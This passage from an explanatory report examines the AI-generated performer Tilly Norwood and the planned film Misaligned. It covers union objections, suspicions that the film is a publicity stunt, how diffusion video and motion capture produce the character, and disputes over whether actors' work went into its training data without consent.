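The union also said that such characters use "stolen performances to put actors out of work" and devalue human artistry. The threat to jobs is hard to reconcile with the claim about audiences, because a character that nobody wants to watch will not replace many actors. The union could answer that producers might use synthetic performers where viewers are least attentive. In *AI actor Tilly Norwood set for debut amid controversy*, an article for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, Pierrepont (2026) suggests that lower-budget productions may be tempted to replace actors in some background and supporting roles.

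The union reminded producers bound by its contracts that they "generally" have to give notice and bargain before using a synthetic performer. TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Refutes the Idea of ‘AI Actors’ Like Tilly Norwood* printed the sentence without "generally", which makes the duty sound absolute.

The charge of theft and the threat to actors' jobs are separate objections. If Particle6 showed that it had licensed all its training data, it would answer the charge of theft, but actors could still lose work to the character. Any performers whose work went into the software without their consent would have a grievance even if *Misaligned* flopped and cost no actor a job.

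### What the union has said since

The union statement quoted in coverage of *Misaligned* in July 2026 dates from September 2025, though readers could easily have taken it for a response to the film. The New York Sun's *AI ‘Actor’ Tilly Norwood to Lead First Feature Film* ran the sentence about life experience directly below its headline, followed by "the actors union says". Pierrepont also quoted the union without a date. Williams, in *AI ‘actor’ Tilly Norwood to star in comedy feature film Misaligned*, correctly told Australian readers that the statement came from the previous year, and Bloomberg had quoted from it in a report time-stamped 30 September 2025.

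ABC News asked the union for comment on 6 July, the day of the announcement. It also asked Actors' Equity, the US stage actors' union, which is separate from the British union Equity. Neither seems to have answered. As of early December 2026, the actors union does not appear to have issued a second statement. No new comment on the film can be found from its president, Sean Astin, or its chief negotiator, Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, though either may have mentioned it in an interview that attracted no attention.

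An interview with Astin came out on 14 July, but according to Roll Call's *For Sean Astin, it’s see and be seen … on C-SPAN* (2026), it took place on 1 July, five days before the announcement, so it was not a response. Astin was in Washington to promote the No FAKES Act, a bill that would give people an intellectual property right in their own voice and likeness. He said performers trade on both, and "that's what they're paying us for". Such a right would help an actor whose face somebody had copied, but it would be much less useful against a character that resembles nobody in particular.

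According to Pierrepont, Astin also argues that such characters draw on other people's work, and that those people must receive credit and payment. Pierrepont does not say when Astin made this argument.

In March 2026, the union was bargaining for a charge on AI film characters (Swezey, 2026, *Actors union is bargaining for ‘Tilly tax’ on AI film characters*). In June, its members ratified a contract that its leaders say protects them against synthetic actors (Dalton, 2026, *Actors’ union approves 4-year contract with studios and streamers*). Astin called the contract "a very strong deal" in the union's magazine. By bargaining over the terms for using synthetic performers, the union accepts that some producers will use them, so its position in practice is milder than its statement.

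### Actors' objections in 2025 and in July 2026

Most of the well-known actors who objected in autumn 2025 were reacting to news that agents might sign the character. Emily Blunt pleaded with the agencies on a podcast to "stop taking away our human connection," Far Out's *Equity condemns AI-actor Tilly Norwood* reported. According to Pierrepont, Melissa Barrera suggested that actors leave any agency that signed the character, and Natasha Lyonne wanted the guilds to boycott any such agency. TheWrap also listed Simu Liu, Lukas Gage, Mara Wilson and Nicholas Alexander Chavez among those who spoke out.

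A boycott was a sensible threat, because an agency depends on commission from its human clients and would lose more if they left than it would gain from one character. Van der Velden had said in Zurich that she expected to announce an agency deal within months. No agency appears to have announced one since, though it is unclear whether the actors' threats contributed to that.

Whoopi Goldberg said that audiences could still tell AI performers from human ones because "we move differently". Williams recalls that Amy Poehler, hosting *Saturday Night Live* that October, called the character a "stupid robot" that would "never be able to write a joke". Poehler's criticism is slightly off target for an actress, since actors mostly perform jokes written by other people, and Particle6 says it will hire writers for *Misaligned*.

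A critic quoted in the headline of Smith's October 2025 report made a more pointed complaint, that it was no surprise the first major AI actor was "a young woman they can fully control". Unlike a human actress, the character cannot refuse a scene, ask for changes to it or walk off the set, and that would be a poor reason for a producer to prefer it. Van der Velden can reply that she is a woman and an actor herself, and that animators have always controlled their heroines completely. But few animated heroines are meant to pass for real women. The plot of *Misaligned* includes a seductive bot, which will probably revive the complaint.

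The reaction in July 2026 was much smaller. Hot Press' *AI actor Tilly Norwood will debut in feature film Misaligned* (2026) reported a "widespread industry backlash", citing two posts on X. The writer and director Spyder Dobrofsky did not think "anyone in the entire world wants to see this". Luke Barnett, an actor and film-maker, told people not to let the headlines scare them. Williams also wrote of a "major backlash from Hollywood", but all the examples in her article are from 2025.

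Barnett seems to be the only actor the press quoted by name on the film itself. Blunt, Goldberg and the others may feel they have said enough, so their silence does not mean they have changed their minds. Still, there is little evidence of a new revolt among actors in July.

### Equity's position

Because the studio is in London, Equity, the British actors' union, has a closer interest in it than its American counterpart does. Shannon Sailing, who organises Equity's members in audio and new media, said in an Instagram interview that the character was an AI tool and "not a performer". She added that the tool was made from performers' work and that Equity was concerned about where that work had come from, according to mxdwn. Van der Velden also calls AI a tool, so she and Sailing disagree mainly about what went into it. Paul Fleming, Equity's general secretary, went further, telling Sky News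 that the program had created something "fundamentally disconnected from the work of acting".

In a statement in early October 2025, Equity demanded transparency, consent and payment. It also said it was supporting a member who believed the character's makers had used her image and performance without permission, as TheWrap's *AI Actress Tilly Norwood Rejected by More Acting Unions* reported. Equity's case is narrower than the American union's, because a studio could in principle meet all three demands and still make the film.

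Equity then tried to put pressure on companies through data protection law, which entitles people in Britain to ask a company what personal data it holds about them. According to Digital Watch's *UK actors’ union demands rights as AI uses performers’ likenesses without consent*, Fleming threatened to coordinate such requests on a large scale against technology and entertainment companies. Thousands of requests at once would be expensive to answer, and the responses might include evidence about training data that no developer has volunteered.

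Equity also sought a collective agreement. The law firm Wiggin reported that, after the American contract in June 2026, Equity said it would "accept no less than the global industry standard on AI protections". On 17 November, *Equity secures AI protections for performers* (Creamer, 2026) reported a deal with Pact, the producers' trade body, which lists Particle6. Fleming claimed the deal had "the best AI provisions in the business". Equity recommended the offer, and almost 8,000 members had until 30 November to vote on it. The outcome is not yet clear. Equity does not seem to have commented on *Misaligned*.

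The Canadian union ACTRA added in October 2025 that the character was a reminder of "why moral rights matter". Moral rights include a creator's or performer's right to be credited for their work and to object when somebody distorts it. Consent forms and fees would not fully answer this concern, because a performer might accept payment for training data and still dislike what a studio did with the result. ACTRA's chief negotiator, Marie Kelly, also complained that a synthetic performer does not eat, buy goods or pay taxes. This argument is weaker, since the same is true of film equipment, and the people who make the character do all three.

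### The suspicion of a publicity stunt

Barnett dismissed the announcement. "This is all a scam," he wrote. "The industry isn't hiring Tilly Norwood." Richard Crouse, a Canadian film critic, told Vennavally-Rao he suspected it was a bit of a stunt.

Similar doubts predate the film. Semafor's *Actors' union rails against AI performer* (2025) reported an expert's view that no "serious" Hollywood executives were developing AI characters. Particle6 has since given sceptics more reason for doubt by announcing a lead and a synopsis without a director or distributor, and by saying on its website that getting people talking was the point. At the end of September 2026, the character "spoke with an NBC affiliate in Los Angeles" about its upcoming film and the backlash, according to NBC News' *AI-generated actress on film debut and Hollywood backlash* (2026). The station gave the studio free advertising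 by interviewing its product as if it were a star.

"Scam" is too strong, though, because Particle6 said openly that the film was its own and at an early stage, and the company has staff, finished shorts and months of test scenes. Barnett's other sentence is better supported. No outside producer is publicly known to have hired the character, although van der Velden says she has refused offers. Studios announce many real films to get attention, but the stunt theory would become much more plausible if another year passed without a director or a shoot.

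Crouse doubted the character's appeal on the grounds that it has "virtually no social media interaction". That claim is doubtful, as Far Out counted more than 46,000 followers on the character's Instagram account in autumn 2025. Many of them may have followed it because of the controversy, but that may also draw some people to the film.

The union wants actors to fight the character publicly because it threatens their livelihoods, while the sceptics advise against this because they see it as mainly a publicity device that public anger sustains. Van der Velden has said she was pleased with the backlash. The sceptics are probably right about this character, which might be known only for starring in an obscure sketch if not for the 2025 row. But the union also has to consider future studios, which may have better software and no interest in publicity.

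### AI for effects, but not for the lead

Some film-makers accept the technology but reject the casting, including two who spoke to Pierrepont. Jeff Most, a writer, director and producer, sees a use for AI in visual effects, in organising work and in cutting production costs. But he said, "Screen acting lives in the eyes," and that actors enliven a script in ways that "a digital actor simply can't replicate". Matthew Nevin, an independent producer and director, also regards AI as a production tool and no substitute for performers. He worries about consent, transparency and audience trust, and says that independent film depends on instinct and real emotion.

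Most and Nevin can consistently accept any amount of effects software around an actor and object only when there is no human performer. Such software already alters actors' faces. Reuters gave the example of "de-aging", which lets an actor play a younger version of themselves. The actor still decides when to look away and how long to wait before answering. A producer could apply this rule without being hostile to AI.

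Some of these objections, however, depend on the limits of current tools. Most's argument would lose much of its force if next year's software produced a convincing glance, and better software would similarly weaken Goldberg's remark about movement and Crouse's complaint that the eyes in AI films "don't look real". Nevin's concern about trust would remain even if the picture were perfect, and might grow, because viewers would then depend entirely on the studio to tell them what they were watching.

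### Does acting require lived experience?

The union's remark about life experience would still apply if Particle6 had paid for all its training data and no actor had lost a job. The argument is roughly that an actor who plays a widow may never have been widowed, but has lost someone or something, and uses that memory to judge where the voice should break. Software has no such memory, so on this view it can only imitate the look and sound of grief, and audiences will eventually notice that no experience lies behind the performance.

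Actors disagree about how much their work depends on their own experience and emotion. Some train to call up their own memories, while others build a part from posture, voice and timing. The French philosopher Denis Diderot argued in *The Paradox of the Actor*, written in the 1770s, that great actors feel nothing on stage and reproduce the signs of emotion with complete control. If he was right, a lack of emotion would not disqualify a performer. But Diderot's ideal actor still needed judgement, and had to understand an emotion to imitate it. Dogs and small children give moving performances on film without that judgement or understanding, though the director and editor supply most of it.

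Animation and puppetry are a better test of the union's argument, and van der Velden relies on them. A puppet has no childhood either, but people still cry over it. If the union meant that the figure on the screen must have had a life, its objection would also apply to *Pinocchio*.

It clearly does not mean that. The union's members include puppeteers and voiceover artists, and in October 2026 the members ratified new contracts for television animation, according to Ray (2026), in *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New 4-Year TV Animation Contracts*. A puppeteer performs with hand and voice while the audience watches the puppet. In animation, voice actors and animators build the performance over months. Astin himself, as Samwise in *The Lord of the Rings*, played long scenes with Gollum, a computer-generated creature whose voice and movements came from the actor Andy Serkis.

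The argument is therefore more convincing as a claim that a person must have given the performance the audience sees. Crouse applies this standard to Val Kilmer, who died in 2025 and whom film-makers have recreated with AI for *As Deep as the Grave*. Although Kilmer had a lifetime of experience and the software had his whole career to imitate, Crouse calls the result "a mirage of Val Kilmer" because Kilmer never gave that performance.

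Whether *Misaligned* meets this standard depends on how Tilly's performance is made. If an actor plays her through motion capture, the film has a performer with life experience to draw on, and the union's complaint would then be about the actor's credit and pay. If a model generates Tilly's expressions from written descriptions, people will still write the scenes, describe the shots and choose between the results. That work takes skill, but it is closer to directing and editing than to acting, and much less like puppetry than van der Velden's comparison suggests.

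The union's accusation about training data also weakens its claim that Tilly's acting is empty. If the software learned from thousands of performances by people who had experienced love and loss, some of their skill at expressing those feelings may carry over into her acting. The more moving Tilly is, the harder it will be to say that no human experience lies behind her performance, and the stronger the performers' case for payment will look.

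Blunt's plea for "human connection" does not depend on how good the software gets. A program on a phone can beat the world chess champion, but people still follow games between humans because they care who is playing. Some filmgoers may likewise want to know that a person gave the performance, even if they could never tell by looking.

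## How Tilly Norwood is generated and how much of the performance is human

Particle6 can put Tilly Norwood on screen in three ways, only one of which involves a human actor. *An Interview with Tilly Norwood (Part 1)* (Brodesser-Akner, 2026), a reprint of the first half of a *New York Times Magazine* profile, describes all three. Staff can type a prompt, such as a request for a chase scene, and software generates the whole performance. An actor can play the scene on camera, and software replaces the actor's face and body with the character's. In a live conversation, software generates the character's words, voice and face in real time.

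The studio has not named its tools for *Misaligned*. IBM expects a mixture of fully generated scenes and motion capture, which is a reasonable guess given what Particle6 has made so far. Most of what outsiders know about the method comes from that earlier work, especially the 2025 sketch *AI Commissioner*.

### Designing the face

To create a new face, a designer usually types a description into an image model, then rewords it or feeds the best picture back in. Particle6 has been fairly open about this stage. Van der Velden began by telling ChatGPT that together they would make "the most famous actress", according to Brodesser-Akner, and asked for symmetrical features, green eyes and long hair. One early result looked like anime and another like a character from a fantasy game. Many resembled Kim Kardashian, most were too sexual, and some had three legs or six fingers. Van der Velden tried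 dark hair and brown eyes, asked for realistic pores, and found that simple prompts worked best. The last change was to add freckles, on 6 March 2025.

Particle6's founder chose the name in much the same way, deciding for herself which of the software's suggestions were good. She told the Dutch magazine *Masters* that the AI first proposed "Nova Lux", which she disliked, and that she then considered Tilly Warner before settling on a name nobody else seemed to have. Her editor thought it was terrible. Primetimer reported that she had also thought about making the character half robot but decided that a realistic woman would get more of a reaction.

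### What the 2,000 iterations were

The best-known number about the character, 2,000, comes from this search. Tom's Guide's *I dug into how AI actress Tilly Norwood was trained* reported, citing van der Velden, that her team needed more than 2,000 iterations to "teach" the AI to act. Her own remarks, however, are about the character's appearance. She told The Ankler that the team went through "about 2,000 photos" to find the right Tilly and then began recreating her. She gave Priestley a figure of almost 2,000 and said so many were needed because the tools of the time were worse at keeping a face consistent. At the industry conference Content London, she said that many of the versions were "too beautiful" or didn't look like the girl next door.

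Gamerman's *Inside the creation of AI actress Tilly Norwood* (The Wall Street Journal, December 2025) also says that the character took 2,000 iterations to create. IBTimes UK's *AI Actress Tilly Norwood Explained* says that the team produced more than 2,000 before approving the final version. The mistake may have come from a report like CBS News' *There's a new face in Hollywood, generated by AI*, which mentions the 2,000 iterations in one sentence and says in the next that van der Velden then "began to teach her to act". A hurried reader could easily confuse the two. In the CBS account, the acting tests came after the iterations, and van der Velden thought the results were poor.

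Training changes a model's weights, so choosing among designs doesn't count as training. When van der Velden rejected a picture with six fingers, the weights stayed the same, and the next picture differed because she had changed the prompt or the software had started from a different random pattern. By the end of the search, Particle6 had a picture it liked and some knowledge of how to get more like it.

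Talk of the character improving involves the same confusion. Van der Velden told *Masters* that its acting was far better than it had been in June 2025, and credited the speed of AI development. That is probably right, but it means that other companies released better models, not that the character learned through practice.

### From noise to moving pictures

For the sketch, Particle6 used two video models, Google's Veo 3 and ByteDance's Seedance. Neither the studio nor van der Velden has explained in any detail how the models work, beyond her remark to Priestley that the network learns the shape of a face and then "de-noises". The description below is of the common design for such models.

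The software first compresses the video because it contains so much data. Five seconds of video at 24 frames a second and 1280 by 720 pixels contains about 332 million colour values. One common scheme keeps 16 numbers for each block of eight by eight pixels across four frames, which leaves about 6.9 million numbers, one forty-eighth as many.

During training, the developer takes a compressed clip *x* and mixes it with random noise *n* of the same size:

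*mixture = (1 − t) · x + t · n*

Here *t* runs from 0, a clean clip, to 1, pure noise. The model receives the mixture, *t* and a description of the clip, and estimates *n − x*, the direction from the clip to the noise. The developer adjusts the weights to make the estimate more accurate and repeats this with a very large number of clips.

To generate a new video, the software starts at *t* = 1 with only noise and a prompt. The model estimates the direction of the noise, the software takes a small step the opposite way, and this repeats perhaps 50 times. The early steps settle the layout of the shot and the large movements, and the later ones fill in details such as eyelashes. Often the model also makes a second estimate at each step without the prompt, and the software exaggerates the difference between the two estimates so that the result follows the prompt more closely. Finally, a decoder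 turns the compressed numbers into frames.

Because the starting noise is random, the same prompt produces a different performance each time. In *An Interview with Tilly Norwood (Part 2)*, Brodesser-Akner (2026) describes directing the character in a break-up scene by prompt. Within four seconds she had four versions, most of them passable but none great. The software had filled in everything she left out, including how the character would move its eyes.

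Van der Velden told Priestley that with prompting "you might get lucky" and you might not. She compared the character in *Masters* to a wild horse that sometimes surprises the team, but told Webb, "I'm in control of what Tilly does." Both descriptions are fair, because she controls what the studio releases but can only influence what the model generates.

### Keeping the same face for 90 minutes

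Within one clip, the model removes noise from all the frames together and compares each part of the video with the others, so the face at the end usually matches the face at the start. In the standard design, doubling a clip's length roughly quadruples the number of comparisons, which is one reason the video models of 2025 typically produced only several seconds at a time. The next clip starts from new noise, without any information from the previous one. A prompt for a young woman with freckles and brown hair fits millions of faces, so the face can change between clips.

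Besides giving the model reference pictures with every prompt, a studio can fine-tune it, which means training it further on a few dozen pictures of the character until the face is stored in the weights or in a small add-on. A fine-tuned model tends to reproduce the face better from angles that no reference picture shows. This training teaches the model the character's face but doesn't teach it how to act.

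Particle6 has not said whether it fine-tunes a model on Tilly Norwood, but its work on the sketch looks more like the reference method. Broadcast International published a list of the software used with its July 2025 interview with van der Velden. According to that list, the studio made still pictures of the characters with Google's Imagen 4, varied the characters and settings with Runway and Flux, and then turned pictures into video with Veo 3 and Seedance. Van der Velden said at the time that it was now possible to take characters straight from photographs, whereas consistency had been a problem only months earlier.

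Tilly's face can be created separately from the rest of a picture. To illustrate the profile, *New York Times Magazine* staff prompted ChatGPT for images of a young woman, specifying details such as crossed ankles and where her right hand should rest. Particle6 then altered the images until the woman looked like Tilly.

All of this is harder in a feature film. If shots averaged five seconds, a two-minute sketch would have 24 and a 90-minute film would have 1,080. If the software had a 99% chance of getting the face right in each shot, independently of the others, the sketch would have a 79% chance of containing no mistakes, and the film would have a chance of about 1 in 50,000.

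A studio could fix the ten or eleven bad shots by redoing them. Faults that nobody can see in a single shot are worse, such as a nose that becomes slightly narrower over twenty scenes. Some of these build up when an editor uses the last frame of one clip as the first frame of the next, because small errors in the first clip carry over to the second. Production may also last about a year, and in that time a supplier may replace its model with one that draws the face a little differently. IBM recommends recording which model generated each shot.

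The audience also has to believe in one person who laughs, walks and loses her temper in a recognisable way throughout the film. A human actor provides most of that consistency without being asked, but with prompted shots somebody has to check for it 1,080 times.

### Voice, lips and finishing

A voice model turns written lines into speech and can copy a voice from a short sample so that the character sounds the same throughout. Some video models generate sound and lip movement together. With others, a separate program redraws the mouth in each frame to match a finished recording.

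In the sketch, Particle6 used Veo 3 to create the characters and their voices, and ElevenLabs' voice software to copy and repair the voices. It cleaned up the sound with Adobe Podcast, edited and colour-graded the footage in Premiere Pro, and sharpened the pictures with two Topaz products. Apart from the voice work, much of this is also done in conventional television editing.

Van der Velden told Broadcast International that AI makes it possible to replace a line completely during the edit, whereas on a normal shoot one can't really change anything after filming. This is convenient for a writer, but it means the character may say a line that the actor whose performance underlies the image never spoke.

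### The 2025 sketch

The list of software used for *AI Commissioner* has ten lines but includes eleven products, and one of them, Premiere Pro, is an ordinary editing program. Reports usually say that the production used ten pieces of AI software and that ChatGPT wrote the script, but both statements are slightly imprecise.

Van der Velden called ChatGPT "sort of a writing partner". She briefed it on the television industry, the audience and what is funny about the business, then responded to its ideas as an executive producer would and revised the script after feedback from many people.

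No actor performed in the sketch, but van der Velden did something close to directing. When a character asked whether Tilly could cry on Graham Norton's chat show, the software first put the stress in the wrong place. She wanted the voice to sound more doubtful and had to keep trying different words to get that effect. The two-minute film, which had almost 20 characters at one point, took her about a month. According to IBTimes UK, reviewers still noticed stiff movements and unnatural expressions.

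### *Take the Lead* and the test scenes

A human, van der Velden, acted out the part on camera for the March 2026 music video, and software layered the character over her. The Drop's *Particle6 AI actor Tilly Norwood stars in musical comedy video* (2026) lists this technique, called performance capture or motion capture, among those that became available only that year. Older motion capture often needs a suit with markers or sensors, but this video needed only a camera. The day after the release, Brodesser-Akner writes, Particle6 posted an Instagram video with the character singing in the top half and van der Velden acting in the bottom half, both punching with a tight fist on the word "fake".

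Software of this kind generally detects body position, head angle and expression in each frame of the recording, then generates matching frames with a different face. CBS News watched another company, Kartel.ai, do this with the reporter Jo Ling Kent, using photographs from her Instagram account for the face and a recording made on a phone for the movement. The Malaysian news site Business Today wrote that van der Velden used her own "likeness" to form the character's mannerisms. "Movements" would be a better word, since the character does not look like her.

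Particle6 credits 18 people with the video, in eleven kinds of job that include comedy writer and "creative prompter". The notice at the start of the video, which Futurism quotes, gives a shorter list that ends with "an actor". Because the performance came from one person, the total of 18 shows how much human work went into the whole video but is little guide to the performance.

Even that performance is not entirely van der Velden's. The character sings "I am still human" to music that Particle6 generated with Suno, an AI music program. Brodesser-Akner reports that van der Velden produced the song by feeding ChatGPT an essay she had written for *Variety*. Both accounts can be true if ChatGPT drafted the lyrics and Suno set them to music. Suno normally generates the singing too, so van der Velden was probably miming to a synthetic voice. In that case, the software had already set the length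 of each note and the timing of each breath, and she matched her face and body to them.

The test scenes made in spring 2026 are closer to what *Misaligned* would need. An unnamed director, whose films have grossed at least $250 million, asked to experiment with the character and flew to London to direct several scenes of a workplace drama. Particle6 hired a director of photography, a costume designer and a composer, and created two more AI characters. Van der Velden played Tilly through motion capture. The director told Brodesser-Akner that she was good at it and took notes well. The profile does not mention who or what performed the other two parts.

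These are very probably among the test scenes the studio cited in July when it announced the film. If so, the studio's conclusion that AI can support serious drama rests partly on the work of a trained actor. Nobody outside the project can judge the scenes yet, because Particle6 has not released them and Brodesser-Akner did not see them. She did watch van der Velden's old comedy series, *Miss Holland*, and thought van der Velden's acting was the most compelling art she came across while reporting the story.

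### The live chat character

Particle6 uses a separate system for Norwood's live appearances because the video has to be generated during the conversation. At 24 frames a second, that means a new frame about every 42 milliseconds, with no chance for anyone to check it first, whereas a film-maker can wait an hour for a good shot. According to Brodesser-Akner, ChatGPT supplies the words, ElevenLabs supplies the voice, and the avatar company Tavus combines them into a talking person on a video call.

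The parts come from different companies and can be changed separately. Intellyx's *Tavus* explains that customers bring their own language model, while Tavus focuses on reading and imitating facial expressions and tone of voice. SiliconANGLE's *Tavus toolkit lets developers create video ‘digital twins’* (2024) reported Tavus's claim that its avatars replied within one second. But in Brodesser-Akner's first interview with the character, there was a long pause before each answer, and the character's head briefly swelled whenever she asked a question.

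Overnight, Mark Whelan, who runs strategy and operations at Particle6, read the transcript, adjusted the prompts and asked ChatGPT how to make the character seem more natural. By the next day, the pauses were shorter and the head kept its shape. Rewording a prompt would not obviously stop the head from swelling, so the team probably changed something in the video system too. Brodesser-Akner wrote that the character had "grown and changed", though this followed Whelan's edits to its prompts. The studio also employs a "head of character", Webb reports, and van der Velden told Priestley that guardrails keep the character from discussing certain topics.

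Particle6 prepared the interactive version for a larger audience that September. Advanced Television's *IBC 2026 announces speakers from Netflix, Google, Meta, FIFA* (2026) said that it would appear virtually beside van der Velden at the IBC trade show in Amsterdam. A public test lasting a few days was to begin on 16 September. Priestley (2026), in *Tilly Norwood finds her voice*, reported the company's claim that the character spoke about 30 languages and remembered previous conversations. Systems like this generally remember by storing notes and adding them to later prompts, which again does not change the model's weights. Particle6 does not appear to have published results from the test.

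The chat character's answers are not a reliable guide to how Tilly Norwood acts, because the language model that writes them does not generate the character's face in a film scene. When Brodesser-Akner asked about its method, the chat character replied "tension, mainly" and praised the American acting teacher Sanford Meisner. The model was producing the sort of thing an actress might say in an interview.

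### One close-up

The table shows who or what would make the main decisions with each method in a close-up where the character sits on a talk-show sofa, says "I'm fine" and starts to cry.

| Decision | Prompted shot | Motion-captured shot | Live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| The line | A writer, perhaps with ChatGPT | A writer, perhaps with ChatGPT | ChatGPT, within the staff's instructions |
| The timing | Mostly the video model; an editor trims it | The actor; an editor trims it | The voice software and the system's delay |
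| The expression | The prompt names the emotion and the model supplies the face | The actor, as redrawn by the software | The avatar software |
| The final take | A director or editor, from many versions | A director or editor, from several takes | Nobody; viewers see the first attempt |

In the prompted version, a director might write that the woman hesitates, tries to smile and then gives way. The model turns this into a smile of a particular kind and length. If it is wrong, the director can ask for less of it or generate twenty more, and may well end up with something moving. But the director has found that smile rather than designed it, much as a street photographer finds a face in the crowd.

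In the captured version, the actor decides when the smile fails, perhaps after talking with the director about why the woman is lying. The software then transfers the expression to a face with different proportions, and may lose a slight tightening around the eyes or add one the actor never made. If the actor's eyes stay dry, someone can prompt the software to add tears, which then become the most noticeable thing in the shot. Van der Velden told Priestley that she combines the two methods to get the best performance, so a single scene may contain both, and a viewer couldn't reliably tell them apart.

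The live version could say "I'm fine" too, though only if ChatGPT happened to choose those words.

### How well "AI actress" describes the result

Calling Tilly Norwood an "actress" is misleading for the motion-captured work, because Van der Velden is the actress and the character is a digital costume she wears. TheWrap noted that her part in *Take the Lead* made the character less wholly synthetic than before, although what this means under union contracts is a separate matter. Particle6 makes a point of crediting 18 humans, so it is odd that it applies the word "actress" to the digital character.

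"AI actress" is more accurate for a prompted scene, because the model supplies much of the timing and expression, which are a large part of what people mean by acting. But it generates each clip without information about what the character went through in the previous scene, unless someone puts that in the prompt. The director and editor have to keep track of the character's experiences and decide what to hold back for the ending, which are parts of an actor's job that the model can't do.

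The chat character acts most independently of the three versions, since no person chooses its words as it speaks. But it improvises as a celebrity called Tilly Norwood rather than playing scripted roles, and it is the version least likely to star in a feature film.

Sean Astin, the president of the actors union, told CBS News that "avatar" and "character" seemed fair labels for Tilly Norwood, and "Actress, not so much." Judging by how Particle6 has worked so far, he is right. "Avatar" suits the captured scenes especially well because it implies that somebody is operating the figure. If van der Velden performs the lead in *Misaligned* as she did in the test scenes, the credits should say that she plays Tilly, just as the credits of *The Lord of the Rings* say that Andy Serkis plays Gollum.

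## Whether the character was built from actors' work without consent

The actors union charges that performers' work went into Tilly Norwood without permission. This charge combines three claims: that the software learned from footage of actors, that the character copies a particular person, and that someone was owed permission or money. The software very probably learned from footage of actors, but there is little evidence that the character copies any one person. The law on payment is unsettled, and even if the AI companies lose, actors might get nothing because they seldom own the films they appear in.

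### What the models learned from

Particle6 used two video models for *AI Commissioner*, Google's Veo 3 and ByteDance's Seedance. It did not choose the footage used to train them and cannot remove any of it, yet every expression the models generate depends on weights shaped by that footage.

CNBC's *Creators say they didn’t know Google uses YouTube to train AI* (2025) reported, citing an unnamed source, that Google trains Veo 3 on videos from YouTube, which it owns. Google confirmed that it trains AI models on YouTube videos, but said it uses only a subset and honours specific agreements. TheWrap's *YouTube Videos Are Being Used to Train Google’s AI ‘Responsibly’* noted that the size of the subset is unclear, and Thubron's *YouTube creators unaware Google uses their videos to train AI* reported that Google offers no way to opt out.

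YouTube has more than 20 billion videos, and many of them show actors, including studio trailers, chat show interviews and actors' showreels. If Google used 1% of the catalogue, or 200 million videos, and one in a thousand of those showed a professional actor at work, the model would have learned from 200,000 such videos. The true figures may be very different, but Google would have had to filter actors out to avoid using them, and it is not known to have tried.

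Whether anyone gave permission depends on who uploaded the video. Uploaders accept terms that give YouTube a licence to use what they post. A studio that posts a trailer has therefore agreed to some uses of it, though perhaps not knowingly to this use, but the actors in the trailer have not agreed. A fan who posts a scene from a film has no right to license it.

ByteDance has said less about its data. On 13 February 2026, Disney sent the company a letter alleging that it had trained Seedance 2.0 on Disney's works, according to Piracy Monitor's *ByteDance’s Seedance 2.0 AI video generator is a ‘high-speed piracy engine’* (2026). Four other studios sent letters. On 20 February, the Motion Picture Association sent its first cease-and-desist letter to a major AI firm, according to Axios' *Motion Picture Association sends cease-and-desist letter to ByteDance over Seedance 2.0* (2026). Sony asked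 ByteDance to remove its films from the training data, according to the European Commission's IP Helpdesk (2026). ByteDance replied that it respects intellectual property. The letters are accusations by interested parties, and they concern a later version of Seedance than the one Particle6 used in 2025.

In July 2024, the news site 404 Media reported that a leaked spreadsheet showed Runway, another company on Particle6's list of tools, collecting thousands of YouTube videos for training, including videos from major studios' channels. The Ankler nevertheless counted Runway among the "good actors" that work with licensed data. Its interviewer also wrote that van der Velden "works only with licensed material", which is hard to reconcile with her use of Veo 3 and Seedance.

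The Kim Kardashian lookalikes that van der Velden rejected are also evidence, because an image model is unlikely to keep producing Kardashian's face unless it was trained on pictures of her. Brodesser-Akner suspects that home videos and pornography made up much of the training data for the software that designed the face, which could explain why so many early versions of the character were half-dressed. That is a guess, and it doesn't apply to the video models.

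Nobody has produced a list of the actors whose work was used to create the character. Hume (2025), in *Would you watch a film with an AI actor?*, states that it was trained on the performances of "hundreds of actors" but gives no source. If Veo 3 learned from even a small part of YouTube, the number is probably much higher.

### What Particle6 has said

Van der Velden's position on training data has changed. In July 2025, she told Broadcast International that payment was for the technology companies and rights holders to fight out. By November, she agreed in her interview with The Ankler that the data "should be properly licensed and paid for". She also told The Hollywood Reporter, in an interview quoted by Celebitchy's *Creator of AI ‘actor’ Tilly Norwood*, that the tools had trained on "the whole of humanity". The synopsis of *Misaligned* uses the same phrase to describe the source of Tilly's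 shame.

Other statements from van der Velden and Particle6 sound like denials. According to marsmag's *'AI Is Not the Enemy!' AI Avatar Begs for Acceptance*, van der Velden wrote in *Variety* in January 2026 that "we didn't train any systems to create Tilly" and that the studio had not referenced or trained on any specific performer's work. Particle6 says in its FAQ that its projects have "no input from existing intellectual property, copyright or data" without consent and compensation.

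These statements may well be true of what the staff type and upload. Van der Velden says her team may not refer to copyrighted material in prompts or upload unlicensed content to open systems. But if the FAQ's promise is meant to cover the models too, it is almost certainly false. She has also defended the tools by saying they were trained on "publicly available data", but data that anyone can access may still be copyrighted, as a studio's trailer on YouTube is.

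Some critics ask Particle6 for training data it may not have. Tom's Guide complained that the studio refuses to release the dataset it used to train the character. If Particle6 trained no system, that dataset doesn't exist, and the relevant training data belongs to Google, ByteDance and the other suppliers. Particle6 could still publish its prompts and reference pictures, and say which models it will use for *Misaligned*.

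The studio could also choose its suppliers more carefully. In May 2026, van der Velden told *Masters* that she hoped the AI companies had paid for their data, though this was not always clear. Adobe and the start-up Moonvalley both sell video models that they say they trained on material they had the right to use. Those models may be less suited to drama, and a small studio can't make Google change its practices. But a studio that thinks training data should be paid for can at least buy from companies that say they paid for theirs.

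### Briony Monroe's complaint

Briony Monroe, a 28-year-old Scottish actor, is the only performer known to have publicly claimed the face as her own. After Deadline reported on the character in September 2025, several Instagram users said it looked like Monroe, according to Hollywood Life's *Who — or What — Is Tilly Norwood?*. Monroe wrote that somebody might have used an image of her face, and asked people who agreed to comment on the character's post.

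In STV News' *'I believe my face was used to create an AI actress'*, she said she had to sit down when she first saw the character. She thought one medieval-themed picture had a "striking resemblance" to her, though she also said the face changes in every clip and picture. According to Digital Watch, she believes the character has her mannerisms too. Equity sought legal advice on her behalf.

Particle6 replied that it had not used her "likeness, image, voice, or personal data" in any way and had designed the character from scratch. The Laconia Daily Sun reported that Xicoia had given the same answer in October 2025. No lawsuit appears to have followed.

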